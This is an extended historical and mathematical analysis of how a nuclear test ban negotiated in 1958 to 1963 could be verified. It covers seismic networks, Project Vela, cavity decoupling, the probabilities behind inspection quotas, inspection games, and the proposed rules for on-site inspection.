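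American scientists found that an explosion in alluvium, a loosely packed sediment, produced a signal only a seventh as large as one in tuff and a fourteenth as large as one in granite. A country could therefore make a secret test harder to detect by conducting it in alluvium, although the test would probably leave a hollow visible from above.

### The experts' network and the Hardtack II data

In 1958 the Conference of Experts had data from only one underground nuclear test, Rainier. Western scientists estimated that existing stations could identify 90 per cent of events of 20 kilotons or more, half of those of five kilotons or more, and only 5 per cent of those of one kiloton or more. The conference had to decide how much a new network should improve on this.

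Two young American physicists, Harold Brown and Richard Latter, calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events down to one kiloton would take about 650 posts, if five posts had to record a clear first movement for each event. Yevgeni Fedorov, who led the Soviet experts, had proposed 100 to 110 posts, a number chosen for detecting the sound of explosions in the air. Sir William Penney, the head of the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170 posts with about ten seismometers each, and the conference based its recommendation on his plan.

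Penney believed that his network would identify 90 per cent of events down to five kilotons. The remaining tenth would need inspection. Even at the most harmonious point of the talks, the two sides disagreed about how many events that would be. The Soviets thought it would come to about 20 earthquakes a year worldwide, and the Americans about 100.

In October 1958 the Americans carried out a series of tests called Hardtack II. Of its eight underground explosions, only Blanca (19 kilotons) and Logan (five kilotons) gave seismic signals good enough to judge the network by. Analysts at the Air Force office that tracked foreign nuclear tests studied the signals and drew two discouraging conclusions. First, they lowered their estimate of Rainier's magnitude from 4.25 to 4.06, because the best stations near it had given unusually large readings. If an explosion of a given yield makes a weaker tremor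 than expected, it can be confused with more earthquakes, because weak earthquakes are more common than strong ones. Second, they decided that the first movement had to be three times as large as the background noise to be reliable, rather than twice as large, as they had previously thought.

In January 1959 James Wadsworth, then the chief American delegate, told the Soviets that the network would reach 90 per cent identification at about 20 kilotons, not five. Romney then told Congress that between 700 and 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions, 100 to 500 of them in the Soviet Union and China. Richards and Zavales write that by the early 1970s it was clear that the true figure for those two countries was approximately zero.

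Romney's estimate contained several errors, all of which made a test ban look harder to verify. He thought that about 20,000 earthquakes a year worldwide reached magnitude 4, but the modern figure is about 7,500. He thought the experts' network would detect events reliably only down to magnitude 4 or 4.5, but the modern estimate is 3 to 3.5. His formula also assigned too large a yield to each magnitude.

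The error that mattered most for the inspection quota was in the estimated number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union. The Air Force had extrapolated this number from records for just two years, 1932 and 1936. The Soviets challenged the American figures, and some of the Air Force's own scientists doubted them. But according to the National Security Archive, the work was so highly classified that several years passed before a re-evaluation found the mistake.

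The Soviets weakened their case by first refusing to consider the Hardtack II data because the seismometers were not the model that the experts had specified. The Americans replied that their instruments had outperformed that model on small chemical explosions. When the two sides' scientists finally discussed the data, in late 1959, the Soviets raised better objections. Fewer than thirty of the stations that recorded the Blanca and Logan explosions had calibrated instruments good enough to measure a magnitude. The Americans had also averaged in readings from the shadow zone, which lowered the explosions' estimated magnitudes and so raised the number of earthquakes that matched them.

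An American panel led by the physicist Lloyd Berkner reported in March 1959 that each post could detect the first movement much more easily with 100 seismometers instead of ten, and that unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart in the earthquake regions could identify 98 per cent of events down to one kiloton. The panel also asked for about $18 million a year to improve seismology, a field that had been getting some $700,000 from the American government. The government provided the money, and the research became Project Vela.

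### Project Vela corrects the count

Vela paid for a worldwide network of about 125 stations with identical instruments, most of them outside the United States. Its researchers found that a seismometer in a deep borehole was five to ten times as sensitive as one near the surface. Scientists also studied several nuclear tests. Their attempts to locate one of these, Gnome, were embarrassing, but its signal was much stronger than they expected. It was larger than the signal from the Logan test, even though Gnome had a smaller yield, and stations in Japan and Sweden detected it.

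The Soviet Union conducted its first underground test, of about magnitude 4.8, on 11 October 1961. Six stations of the new network and one in Sweden recorded it. A second test followed in February 1962, and Washington announced it the same day. According to Shea's CIA article *Winnowing Wheat from Chaff*, these were the only two Soviet underground tests that American intelligence knew of before the treaty, although smaller ones could have escaped detection.

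Researchers also used newer and better records to revise their count of Soviet earthquakes. Their estimate of shallow earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 fell from 100 a year to about 40, and the number above magnitude 4.0 fell from 600 to 170. FAS's *Progress in Nuclear Test Detection*, a report on the congressional hearings of March 1963, described the overall correction as a factor of two or three.

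The Pentagon published preliminary results on 7 July 1962. A week later Dean landed in Geneva and reportedly told journalists that the United States might not need control posts inside the Soviet Union if enough non-nuclear countries cooperated. Rusk and the disarmament agency sent him a correction the same day. According to the State Department, it said that the results were promising but had not led to any decision to give up the posts or reduce the number of inspections. This left the United States in an awkward position, because its diplomats were still asking for the old quota of inspections after its scientists had publicly halved their estimate of the problem.

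Kennedy's advisers spent the next weeks working out what the data allowed. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Meeting With President Kennedy* records that on 30 July Kennedy understood that a worldwide network of 50 stations could replace the planned 180, with five on Soviet territory instead of 19. Franklin Long, a scientist at the disarmament agency, said the smaller network would work down to 20 kilotons in tuff, whereas the original one was supposed to reach one kiloton. A Pentagon panel under Paul Nitze later estimated that the system in the August draft could detect tests of 1.5 to 3 kilotons in tuff and 10 to 20 in alluvium. Long's figure for tuff may be higher because he meant identification rather than detection, or because the note-taker confused tuff with alluvium. The memorandum mentions "considerable confused discussion" of the stations.

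When the group met again on 1 August, Kennedy secretly taped the conversation, which *The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali, 2001) transcribes. Kennedy understood that Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, had looked at the new data and thought six inspections would be enough. Robert Lovett, a former Secretary of Defense, was much more cautious. He said there had been no scientific breakthrough, only a slight improvement in detection from outside the Soviet Union, and that further research might change the preliminary figures. Dean pointed out that a network with fewer posts on Soviet soil would be slightly worse at identifying explosions. Automatic stations could make up some of the loss, but Wiesner told Kennedy in *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for Science and Technology* that even a well-designed system of such stations would not remove the need for inspections.

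Lovett and McNamara both had reasonable arguments. Vela research had not yet produced a better way to identify an explosion, but it had shown that there were fewer earthquakes to confuse with one than previously thought. That was enough to justify a smaller inspection quota, but not to give up inspections altogether.

The table lists the estimates alongside the American demand. The estimates cover different areas and event sizes, so only the rows for magnitude 4.75 are directly comparable.

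| Date | Estimated events a year | What the estimate covers | American demand for inspections in the USSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1958 | 20 (Soviet) to 100 (American) | Unidentified events of 5 kilotons or more, worldwide | Every suspicious unidentified event |
| Early 1959 | 100 to 500 | Earthquakes indistinguishable from 5 kilotons, USSR and China | No agreed number |
| 1960 | About 100 | Unidentified events above magnitude 4.75, USSR | 20 |
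| Summer 1961 | About 100 | All shallow earthquakes above magnitude 4.75, USSR | 12 to 20 |
| July 1962 | About 40, down from 100 | All shallow earthquakes above magnitude 4.75, USSR | 12 to 20, under review |
| August 1962 to March 1963 | 10 to 15 | Unidentified events of magnitude 4.75 or more, USSR | Fewer than 12 to 20, then 8 to 10, then 7 |

The number of inspections the Americans demanded fell more slowly than the estimated number of unidentified events. Richards and Zavales write that in 1960 the Americans wanted to inspect 30 per cent of unidentified events, but the National Security Archive describes a meeting in May 1960 at which senior officials agreed on 20 per cent. Khrushchev's offer of two or three inspections in December 1962 matched that earlier American rule, since 20 per cent of 10 to 15 events is two or three.

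The comparison is a little unfair to the Americans, because they had abandoned the magnitude 4.75 threshold in the spring of 1962. A comprehensive ban would also cover smaller tests, in a range where unidentified events were more numerous, so a fifth of all unidentified events would have been a larger number. But the Americans no longer presented their figure as a fixed share. Fedorenko used this against them in the New York talks in January 1963. According to the State Department's record, he told Foster that the Americans had cut their quota in half and argued that this proved the earlier numbers had no foundation, which was true of the earthquake count.

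### Decoupling

A smaller number of earthquakes did not affect Latter's argument that the Soviets could muffle a test. A bomb packed tightly into rock crushes and permanently deforms the rock around it, which sends out strong seismic waves. If the bomb hangs in a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls stays low enough for the rock to flex and spring back, so much less of the energy goes into seismic waves. Latter calculated that a cavity could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300.

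George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, told him in July 1959 that if a cavity muffled an underground explosion by a factor of 200, a 100-kiloton bomb would look like half a kiloton. The Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union had about 1,715 seismic events of at least that size every year, and unless the Americans inspected all of them, they would have a negligible chance of catching a small test. Eisenhower concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests". Both numbers behind his conclusion were doubtful, since the earthquake count was wrong and nobody had yet built a cavity of the necessary size.

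The obvious objection was the size of the hole. Robert Bacher, a Caltech physicist who led a study of the problem, told officials that a ten-kiloton test would need a cavity of about a million cubic metres. A sphere of that volume is nearly 125 metres across. He put the cost at two to four million dollars, which a superpower could easily afford, but he thought the scheme impractical. John McCloy, a lawyer who advised on disarmament, called the construction difficulties almost insurmountable. According to a declassified memorandum published by ICAAD, a cave for a 50-kiloton test would be very costly and perhaps impossible to dig. The builder would also have to dispose of the rock secretly, and Allen Dulles, the CIA director, thought his agency could spot earth-moving on that scale fairly easily.

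Other experts were less reassuring. Bacher said that Latter's theory had survived severe scrutiny. Brown wrote to McCone in December 1959 that scientists in Geneva now considered large cavities "much easier" to use than they had previously thought. Engineers already knew how to make big cavities in salt by pumping in water to dissolve it, which avoided much of the digging.

The Berkner panel thought that a cavity would probably make an explosion look ten times smaller, rather than 300 times. British scientists fired small TNT charges in cavities in the summer of 1959, and the Americans did the same in a series called Cowboy in 1960. Both series confirmed that cavities muffle explosions, though Cowboy found a factor smaller than 300. Romney still told Congress in March 1963 that a factor of 200 was possible. That same month, the Harvard Crimson wrongly told readers that the cavity theory had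 "been disproven".

The best evidence on whether a country could muffle nuclear tests in an underground cavity came from the Americans' own attempt. In September 1962 they planned a cavity for a shot of only 100 tons (0.1 kilotons), as part of a Vela project called Dribble. They expected it to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that and had not started on the cavity, even though they did not have to hide the work. Dribble makes a secret series of muffled tests in the tens of kilotons look very unlikely. It does not prove that a determined cheat would have failed, because money was short and the programme may have been badly run.

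The argument also did diplomatic damage. Latter and Hans Bethe, a physicist who favoured a test ban, presented the theory to Soviet scientists in Geneva in late 1959. Bethe later recalled that the Russians "seemed stunned", because it implied that the Americans thought them capable of cheating on a massive scale. They eventually accepted the theory but said nobody had shown that it would work in practice. *Memorandum for the Record by Kistiakowsky* notes that Soviet delegates refused to include decoupled explosions in the joint research programme, calling the American request useless for improving the system or a pretext for more weapons tests. Joint experiments might have reduced the feared factor of 300 to one the two governments could negotiate about.

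### What monitoring can identify since 1963

The method that solved most of the identification problem was almost ready when the negotiators met in Moscow. Besides the P-wave, a seismic event sends waves along the Earth's surface. Underground explosions produce only weak surface waves. James Brune and two colleagues compared more than 100 earthquakes with 35 explosions. They found that, among events of otherwise equal strength, most of the earthquakes made surface waves five to ten times larger than the largest from any explosion. Their paper came out on 1 June 1963, six weeks before Harriman met Khrushchev, but it had no effect on the talks.

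An analyst using this method compares an event's magnitude measured from P-waves, which pass through the Earth, with its magnitude measured from surface waves. One American test in the Aleutian Islands had a surface-wave magnitude of 3.9, while an earthquake with equally strong P-waves would have reached about 6.1. Seismologists also used the method to identify two French tests in Algeria from far away. Unlike first motion, it does not depend on the first instant of a faint signal. By 1971 researchers had shown that it still clearly separated earthquakes from explosions below magnitude 4 for events in Nevada.

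The method needs measurable surface waves, so it also fails for the weakest events. But Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard the United States had wanted in 1963. Sykes and his colleagues could classify every event of magnitude 4.5 or more from its depth, position or surface waves. The Vela network would have needed more stations to detect events in Europe and Asia well enough to enforce a ban. Still, seismologists managed most of this without the experts' 170 posts, which nobody built. Those posts would have lowered the limit from about magnitude 4 to about 3.

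Officials in 1963 could not have counted on progress in identifying explosions. Kistiakowsky had told his colleagues in March 1960 that three years of research could bring major progress, but that this was not guaranteed. But the technical reason for demanding many inspections disappeared only a few years after the negotiations ended.

Detection has improved since then. In 1994 seismologists designed a network of about 50 sites that they expected to detect and locate events down to magnitude 3 or 3.5 in much of Europe, Asia and North America. If the later formulas hold for such small explosions, an unmuffled explosion of magnitude 3.5 has a yield of about 300 tons of TNT in Nevada tuff and about 50 tons at the old Soviet site in Kazakhstan. The National Security Archive reported in 2003 that monitors could detect tests above one kiloton in any environment with high probability.

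More sensitive instruments also pick up more small earthquakes, and some of these happen near test sites. In 1997 American officials leaked intelligence about a suspected Russian nuclear test, and newspapers spread the story. Sykes (1997) argued in *Anatomy of a False Alarm* that there had been no test. His editors complained that the press never gives the same attention to later reports that an alarm was false.

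## How much cheating a fixed number of inspections would deter

Under a quota, the Americans would have had a long list of tremors, most of them earthquakes, and the right to inspect the sites of a few. Whether this would have deterred cheating depended on the chance that an inspection would expose a secret test and on how much the Soviet Union stood to lose if one did.

### The odds of choosing a test

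The American rule of 1960 was to inspect a fifth of the unidentified events. If inspectors chose events at random, a single secret test would have a 20 per cent chance of being inspected. The chance that at least one test would be inspected rises with each additional test.

Suppose that the year's list has N events, that k of them are secret tests, and that inspectors visit q events chosen at random. The chance that they visit at least one test is

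P = 1 − C(N − k, q) / C(N, q)

where C(N, q) is the number of ways to choose q events from N. The fraction is the chance that every visit goes to an earthquake. Take three inspections and 60 events, five of them tests. The first visit misses the tests with a chance of 55/60, the second with 54/59 and the third with 53/58. Multiplying these gives 0.77, so the chance of reaching a test is 23 per cent.

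Inspecting a fifth of the events on a list gives about a two-thirds chance of reaching at least one of five tests, however long the list is. A fixed number of inspections is less likely to reach a test as the list gets longer, so officials needed to know N, the number of events on the list. In February 1963 they disagreed about it.

Foster told CIA director John McCone to expect 40 or 50 unidentified events a year. He thought intelligence could eliminate up to half of them, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963). McNamara accepted about 60, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963). The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1963) used a much higher estimate from the Air Force office that tracked foreign tests. The office expected 170 shallow events a year above the detection limit, of which first motion would identify only 20 as earthquakes.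 Of the remaining 150, 75 would show some sign, not always reliable, of being too deep for a test, and the other 75 would show no sign of a natural origin.

The table applies the formula to these estimates, assuming five secret tests in a year. For simplicity, the list includes these tests.

| Events on the list | 3 inspections | 5 inspections | 7 inspections | 20 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
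| 25 (Foster, after intelligence removes half) | 50% | 71% | 84% | Almost 100% |
| 50 (Foster, before intelligence) | 28% | 42% | 55% | 93% |
| 60 (McNamara) | 23% | 36% | 47% | 88% |
| 75 (Air Force, no sign of natural origin) | 19% | 30% | 40% | 80% |
| 150 (Air Force, all unidentified events) | 10% | 16% | 22% | 52% |

Seven inspections give about twice the chance that three do, except on the shortest list. But the length of the list matters more. Three inspections on Foster's shortest list do slightly better than seven on McNamara's. Seven on the longest Air Force list do slightly worse than three on McNamara's.

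This probably explains much of the disagreement between Foster's agency and the Joint Chiefs. The agency claimed "a good probability" of detecting at least one of a series of tests. The Joint Chiefs replied that, by the Air Force's calculations, the chance of selecting even one was small. With six inspections and five tests, the formula gives a 78 per cent chance for a list of 25 events and 19 per cent for a list of 150, so both sides could have calculated correctly from lists of different lengths.

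The chance of detection also rises with the number of tests. McCone and Foster discussed a fusion bomb that would take six or eight tests to develop into a weapon of even limited effectiveness. If the Soviets held eight tests in a year with 60 events on the list, three inspections would have a 35 per cent chance of reaching at least one test, and seven would have a 65 per cent chance. For a single test, the chances would be only 5 and 12 per cent. Foster accepted that the Soviets could probably get away with one small test or a few, but he thought the Americans would discover a meaningful series.

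Spreading the tests out would not have helped the Soviets much, because the quota would renew every year. Five tests at one a year would carry a 23 per cent chance of a visit under a quota of three and a 46 per cent chance under a quota of seven, almost the same as five tests in one year.

No quota could deter tests too small for the instruments to detect, because those tests would never be listed for inspection. The Joint Chiefs put the detection limit at about one kiloton in granite, two in tuff and 11 to 22 in alluvium. They also said the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission agreed that scientists could study most of the important principles of weapons in tests below three kilotons. This was a serious objection to a comprehensive ban, but it was not a reason to prefer seven inspections to three.

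### Visits that find nothing

The table also assumes that inspectors who visit a real test site always find proof. McNamara warned that a test would be exposed only if the instruments detected it, the Americans picked it from the other events, the search area included the site, and the inspectors found evidence there. Smith, in *Memorandum from Col. Smith to Gen. Taylor, February 18*, listed these as four separate probabilities. Multiplying them gives the overall chance of exposing a single test.

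Many inspections could fail just because the search area was too small. The Air Force estimated that, with well-placed stations, the true site would lie within an area of 700 square kilometres two times out of three. Foster's agency proposed to search only 300 to 500 square kilometres. The Joint Chiefs concluded that, with this limit, more than half of the inspections of real test sites would fail.

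If a visit to a real site finds proof with probability d, the formula becomes

P = 1 − Σ C(k, j) C(N − k, q − j) (1 − d)^j / C(N, q)

where j is the number of tests among the events visited, and the sum covers every possible value of j. With 60 events, five tests and a one-in-two chance of finding proof, three inspections have a 12 per cent chance of exposing a test. Five have 19 per cent, seven have 26 and twenty have 60.

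Smith's own results were far worse. Using data from a paper by Barber, a Pentagon official, he calculated that five inspections a year would have one chance in 100 of discovering a violation under fairly conservative assumptions, and that six would have three chances in 100 under fairly liberal ones. He apparently had a single test in mind. Simple assumptions give a similar number. Five inspections have an 8 per cent chance of choosing one test among 60 events. If the search area includes the site half the time and the team then finds proof a quarter of the time, the overall chance is 1 per cent. For five tests, the chance of exposure would be about 5 per cent at that rate and about 14 per cent at Smith's more liberal figure.

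Barber had concluded that six to eight inspections were satisfactory, because "we want a few good inspections, not a lot of clumsy ones." The formula partly supports him. Three inspections that never fail at a real site have a 23 per cent chance of exposing one of five tests, nearly the same chance as seven inspections that fail half the time. The Americans could therefore have gained almost as much from better search rules as from four more inspections.

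### Choosing which events to visit

Random selection is a pessimistic assumption, since the Americans would have used whatever else they knew to choose which events to inspect. During the Geneva technical talks, Brown reported in *Telegram From Harold Brown to McCone* that almost all events equivalent to a five-kiloton explosion like Rainier would remain unidentified, but he expected "aids of selection" to improve the situation considerably.

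Intelligence can remove harmless events from the list, as Foster hoped, or make the real tests look more suspicious than the earthquakes. Even a modest amount of intelligence could add a lot to a small quota. As an illustration, take five tests among 60 events. If each test were five times as likely as any given earthquake to be the next event the Americans chose, the chance that three inspections would reach a test would rise from 23 to 68 per cent, compared with 47 per cent for seven inspections at random. Seven inspections with the same intelligence would reach one 94 per cent of the time.

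McCone doubted that this intelligence would last. Foster was relying mainly on intercepted communications, and McCone pointed out that the Soviets could stop the interception by using land lines.

The Joint Chiefs objected to using location as a reason to remove events from the list. If the Americans ruled out the Arctic because testing there would be difficult, they would be inviting the Soviets to test there. This is a good reason to keep Arctic events on the list, but the events do not all need an equal chance of inspection. Inspectors could go less often to places where testing was unlikely, without ruling those places out.

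The treaty's rules could also have kept the Americans from using what they knew. Foster's agency wanted an event's location to be established with seismic data submitted to an international commission. The Joint Chiefs complained that the United States could then not use secret intelligence to choose the exact area, and could use data from its classified detection network only by declassifying it. On 12 February Wiesner still listed as unresolved whether each side could choose events on any seismic evidence it considered adequate or had to satisfy fixed criteria, and whether the commission could review the evidence.

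### Dresher's inspection game

The sampling formula ignores the fact that a Soviet planner could count the visits and, once the Americans had used up the year's quota, test without fear of inspection. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, a study for RAND, modelled such problems as a game in which an inspector has a fixed number of inspections to use on a series of events, such as seismic events under a test ban. He also warned that the other side might tamper with the set of events being sampled. A government could do this, for instance, by setting off conventional explosions to make the list longer.

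In the basic game, n events are still to come and the inspector has m inspections left. At each event the inspector decides whether to visit, and the other government decides whether to make it a secret test. It intends to test only once. It gains 1 if the test escapes inspection, loses b if an inspector catches it, and gets nothing if it never tests. A visit to a test always exposes it. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, gives a general solution, of which Dresher had solved the case where b is 1. The cheat's expected gain is

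C(n − 1, m) / s(n, m), where s(n, m) = C(n, 0)b^m + C(n, 1)b^(m−1) + … + C(n, m)

The simplest case has two events, one inspection and a penalty equal to the gain. The cheat would wait for the second event if the inspector always visited the first, and would test at the first if the inspector never visited it. The inspector does best to visit the first event one time in three. A cheat who tests at the first event then succeeds two times in three and is caught one time in three, for an expected gain of 1/3. A cheat who waits finds the inspection already used one time in three and can test safely. Otherwise the inspector still has his visit, so the cheat does nothing. His expected gain is again 1/3, so changing his timing doesn't help him.

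In a year with 60 events, the cheat's expected gain depends heavily on the penalty for exposure. If exposure does the cheat as much harm as a successful test does good, the expected gain is 0.90 with three inspections and 0.77 with seven, so cheating is well worthwhile in both cases. If exposure does ten times as much harm, the expected gain is 0.55 with three inspections but only 0.14 with seven. Seven inspections would therefore have deterred cheating much better than three only if the government strongly feared exposure.

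Part of this gain comes from the cheat's ability to count visits. If he had to fix the date of his test before the year began, and the inspector chose seven of the 60 events at random, he would expect to lose 0.28 with the heavier penalty, so he would do better to obey the treaty. With the same penalty, cheating is slightly worthwhile if he can count visits before choosing when to test.

Dean claimed to Kuznetsov that a quota of two or three would really be a quota of one, because the Americans would never dare to use their last inspection. In the game, an inspector with one visit left should use it on each event with probability 1/(n + b). With 30 events left and a penalty of ten, that probability is 1/40, and he has a 28 per cent chance of still holding the inspection when the final event arrives. Dean was right that the Americans should hold back. But a last inspection that they would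 never use would not deter anyone who knew this, so they also had to be willing to use it.

Von Stengel extends the game to governments that plan several violations, and finds that the inspector's best strategy does not depend on how many they have planned or already got away with. This result is useful because the Americans would not have known how many secret tests they had missed.

Michael Maschler showed in 1966 that the inspector does even better if he can commit in advance to a random schedule. The other side then acts legally as long as any inspections remain. A public promise to choose partly at random might therefore have made a small quota more effective, although it would have limited the Americans' freedom to choose inspections based on intelligence. All these results assume that an inspection at the site of an actual test always detects it, which was far too optimistic in 1963.

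### Lump sums and regional quotas

Some proposals tried to change how the quota was structured instead of its yearly size. When the American and British ambassadors saw Khrushchev on 24 April 1963, they reportedly proposed a single total of inspections to be spread over seven years. NZPA-Reuter reported that the total was believed to be 30 and that the idea probably came from Lord Home. The State Department confirmed the discussion but said that the ambassadors had not mentioned a specific number, so Khrushchev may never have heard the figure of 30.

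Thirty inspections over seven years average slightly more than four a year. If there were 60 events a year and the Americans chose which to inspect at random, they would have a 31 per cent chance of inspecting at least one of five tests held over the seven years. Annual quotas of three and seven would give 23 and 46 per cent. By this measure, the lump sum was an ordinary compromise, somewhat closer to the Soviet figure of three.

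A quota of 30 inspections over seven years would let the Americans save inspections for a suspicious year. If they suspected a series of five tests and used twelve inspections that year, they would have a 69 per cent chance of inspecting the site of at least one. They would also not have to decide every autumn whether to use an inspection or let it expire. But if they used all 30 in the first few years, the Soviets could test without fear of inspection until the seven years were over. The Soviets objected that under such a quota the Americans could use all their inspections in one year and then break the treaty.

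Wiesner took this objection into account by proposing a national quota of 15 inspections over five years and a separate quota of ten for the Kurile Islands. In any one year, the Americans could use up to four inspections from the national quota and three from the Kurile quota. They would average five inspections a year but could make seven in a year that worried them.

The plan relied on where Soviet earthquakes happened, with about 38 per cent in the Kuriles and another 35 per cent in Kamchatka. Wiesner claimed that a national quota of three inspections plus a regional quota of two for the Kuriles would deter cheating about as well as a single quota of five. He also offered an alternative that raised the regional quota to three and extended it to southern Kamchatka, which he said would be equivalent to a single quota of six.

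The sampling formula supports his main claim. If the suspicious events are distributed like the earthquakes, about 23 of McNamara's 60 would be in the Kuriles and 37 elsewhere. The Americans could use the regional quota on the islands and keep all three national inspections for the other 37 events. If the Soviets held five tests outside the Kuriles, the Americans would then have a 36 per cent chance of inspecting at least one, the same as with five inspections among all 60 events. If the Soviets held the five tests in the Kuriles instead, the two regional inspections would give the Americans about a 40 per cent chance. In a year when the Americans used four national inspections outside the islands, their chance of inspecting a test there would rise to 46 per cent, almost as high as under their own demand for seven.

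Wiesner also chose places where the Soviets had little to hide. He wrote that the Kuriles had no important military installations. Soviet long-range missiles landed near Klyuchi in northern Kamchatka, so he suggested drawing the boundary of the regional quota about 100 miles further south. The treaty could also exclude the naval base at Petropavlovsk. Elsewhere, Khrushchev would have had to allow an average of at most three inspections a year.

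Dean had raised a similar idea with Kuznetsov in November 1962. He suggested that scientists from both countries divide the Soviet Union into seismic and non-seismic areas, and thought the two sides could probably distribute the inspections accordingly. Kuznetsov showed no interest. Wiesner's version kept the Soviet number for the whole country and treated the remote islands as an addition, which might have been easier for Khrushchev to accept.

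### Seven against three, and the Soviet claim that the number was political

A government that weighs the odds will avoid a series of tests if the expected loss from exposure is larger than the expected gain from success. If five of 60 events are tests, inspectors choose events at random, and every visit to a test site finds evidence, three inspections will deter the government when the loss from exposure is more than 3.3 times the gain from success. Seven inspections will deter it when the loss is more than 1.1 times the gain. If half of the visits to test sites find nothing, these thresholds rise to 7.3 and 2.8.

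The four extra inspections would therefore make a difference only to a government that was moderately afraid of exposure. Three would be enough if the Soviets thought exposure would be a disaster, and even seven would fail if they thought it would do them little harm. Nobody in Washington could measure how much the Soviet leaders feared it. They had openly broken the moratorium in 1961 and accepted the criticism, which suggests that world opinion alone did not frighten them very much. It also suggests that they could resume testing openly when they wanted to, and so had less need to cheat.

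Seven inspections were a real improvement on three, but there were other ways to improve the odds of catching a violation, and some would have required smaller concessions from the Soviets. The Americans could have asked for larger search areas or the right to use intelligence when choosing which events to inspect, or they could have proposed Wiesner's regional quota earlier.

The Soviets had maintained since 1959 that the number of inspections was a political question. Keeny, in *Memorandum From Keeny to Kistiakowsky*, explained that the Americans objected to excluding technical facts entirely from the decision. Under an instruction to the American delegation, published by the State Department, the choice between a percentage and a fixed number was secondary as long as the figure reflected those facts. Kuznetsov still rejected any scientific basis for the number when he met Dean in November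 1962.

The Soviet claim was partly right, since no formula can determine what chance of exposure is high enough. The 20 per cent rule had no more scientific basis than any other percentage. By 1963 the Americans were no longer following it. The rule would have required twelve inspections for McNamara's 60 events and thirty for the Air Force's 150. The Joint Chiefs noted that they had never approved fewer than twelve.

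The discussion with Kennedy on 18 February 1963 mixed arguments about how much risk the United States could accept with arguments about what the Soviets would sign. According to McCone's notes, McNamara thought that six inspections, or eight to ten, gave a high enough probability to prevent a significant test. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, said that the Soviets would never go above five, and Rusk did not want to reopen the question of numbers.

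The number of inspections was not entirely a political matter, because it affected the chance of catching a secret test. If there were 150 unidentified events a year, three random inspections would have about a 10 per cent chance of reaching at least one of five secret tests. Khrushchev could reasonably argue that a small chance was enough to deter him, but he could not expect the Americans to take his word for it.

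Smith saw that the low odds weakened the American case as well. Some officials defended the low odds by arguing that secret Soviet underground tests could not change the military balance. Smith was not certain of this, but he wrote that if it was true, the Americans did not need an inspection system at all, and the Soviets were right that inspections served political purposes more than technical ones. He believed Washington's main aim was to establish "the principle of inspection", and he feared a poor system would set a poor precedent. He would have preferred a moratorium without inspectors, with the United States ready to resume testing, to a badly inspected treaty that made Americans complacent.

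## What inspectors and automatic stations would have been allowed to do

In early March 1963 Rusk told reporters that arguing over the number of inspections was highly theoretical until the negotiators knew what an inspection was. He said the Geneva talks had produced no satisfactory answer to the question "the number of what?" On 13 March Charles Stelle, an American delegate at the talks, tried to answer it by describing an inspection stage by stage. He said that the American offer of seven inspections a year depended on the terms he described. His speech is in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Eighth Plenary Meeting* (1963).

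The United States and Britain set out their terms for inspections in a joint memorandum on 1 April. According to the French text in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Rapport de la Conférence du Comité des dix-huit puissances sur le désarmement* (1963), they reasoned that with fewer inspections, each one had to deter as much as possible. The memorandum covered only inspections in the three nuclear countries and left the rules for other countries to the treaty itself.

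### Choosing an event

In January the Americans still wanted an official of the control organisation to certify which events were eligible for inspection. By March they preferred what Stelle called "other-side choice", in which the United States and Britain would choose which events to inspect in the Soviet Union, and vice versa. An international commission would pass messages between the two sides and send some of its staff on the inspections, but it would not vote on whether to hold them.

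A government would have had 60 days after a tremor to designate it for possible inspection. It would have had to give the commission the date and place, supported by four clear and consistent arrival times, including P-wave arrivals at three different stations. Stelle said that the treaty's criteria for recognising earthquakes would exclude events deeper than 60 kilometres, certain large events in the deep ocean, and the foreshocks and aftershocks of large earthquakes in either group. Under the depth rule, a Soviet test could have escaped inspection if its depth was miscalculated as badly as Gnome's.

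Supplying the evidence was awkward for the Americans because some of their monitoring stations abroad were secret. Foster told McCone in February that the Americans might have to build duplicate stations, according to a note by McCone that the State Department published.

After the designation, the host country would have a week to send any data of its own. During that week, the other side could send people to collect the records from the automatic stations on the host's territory. The other side would then have one more week to study everything and decide whether to request an inspection. If it made no request in that time, it would lose the right to inspect that event. If it did request an inspection, the host would have five days to reply with its arrangements for receiving the team.

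These stages could have taken up to 79 days from the tremor to the host's reply, or 19 days or less if a government designated the event at once. The delay would have given analysts time to rule out earthquakes, but the host would also have learned which event was under suspicion well before any inspector arrived. A country that had cheated could have used the time to remove its equipment and hide surface signs of the test, although it could have done little about the radioactive rock below.

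### The area, the team and the journey

The side that asked for the inspection would draw the boundary of the search area. The memorandum allowed an ellipse of up to 500 square kilometres, extending no more than 15 kilometres from its centre. An ellipse of that size could be 30 kilometres long and 21 wide.

The Americans had changed their minds about this figure. In 1961 they had proposed 200 or 500 square kilometres, with 19 staffed stations in the Soviet Union to help fix the location, according to an outline of inspection procedures that they gave the Soviets in January and the State Department published. Without those stations they expected to need 700 to 800 square kilometres, because distant instruments locate an event less accurately. In March Stelle said that a careful review had found that a smaller area would probably be adequate.

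The smaller area was easier for the Soviets to accept but made each visit less likely to succeed. If the location errors the Air Force expected followed a bell curve, an area of 500 square kilometres would contain the true site only slightly more than half the time.

The proposed makeup of the inspection team also changed. In January the Americans had suggested that half of the inspectors in the Soviet Union should be American or British and half should come from countries allied with neither side. They would also have let the control organisation choose a broadly international team without anyone from the host country. Stelle's version guaranteed about fourteen technical posts to the nuclear side that was not being inspected, which would also supply the leader. The rest of the team would come from countries outside NATO and the Warsaw Pact. A team of 28 would therefore be half neutral, but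 a team of 20 would have only six neutral inspectors. American inspectors had every reason to search hard for a Soviet test, but they were also the kind of visitors the Soviets suspected of spying.

In his letter of 19 December, Khrushchev listed precautions against spying that he said Dean had suggested: inspectors would fly in Soviet aircraft with Soviet crews and covered windows, and they would carry no cameras. Kennedy replied that inspectors would still need some way to confirm that they were at the right place.

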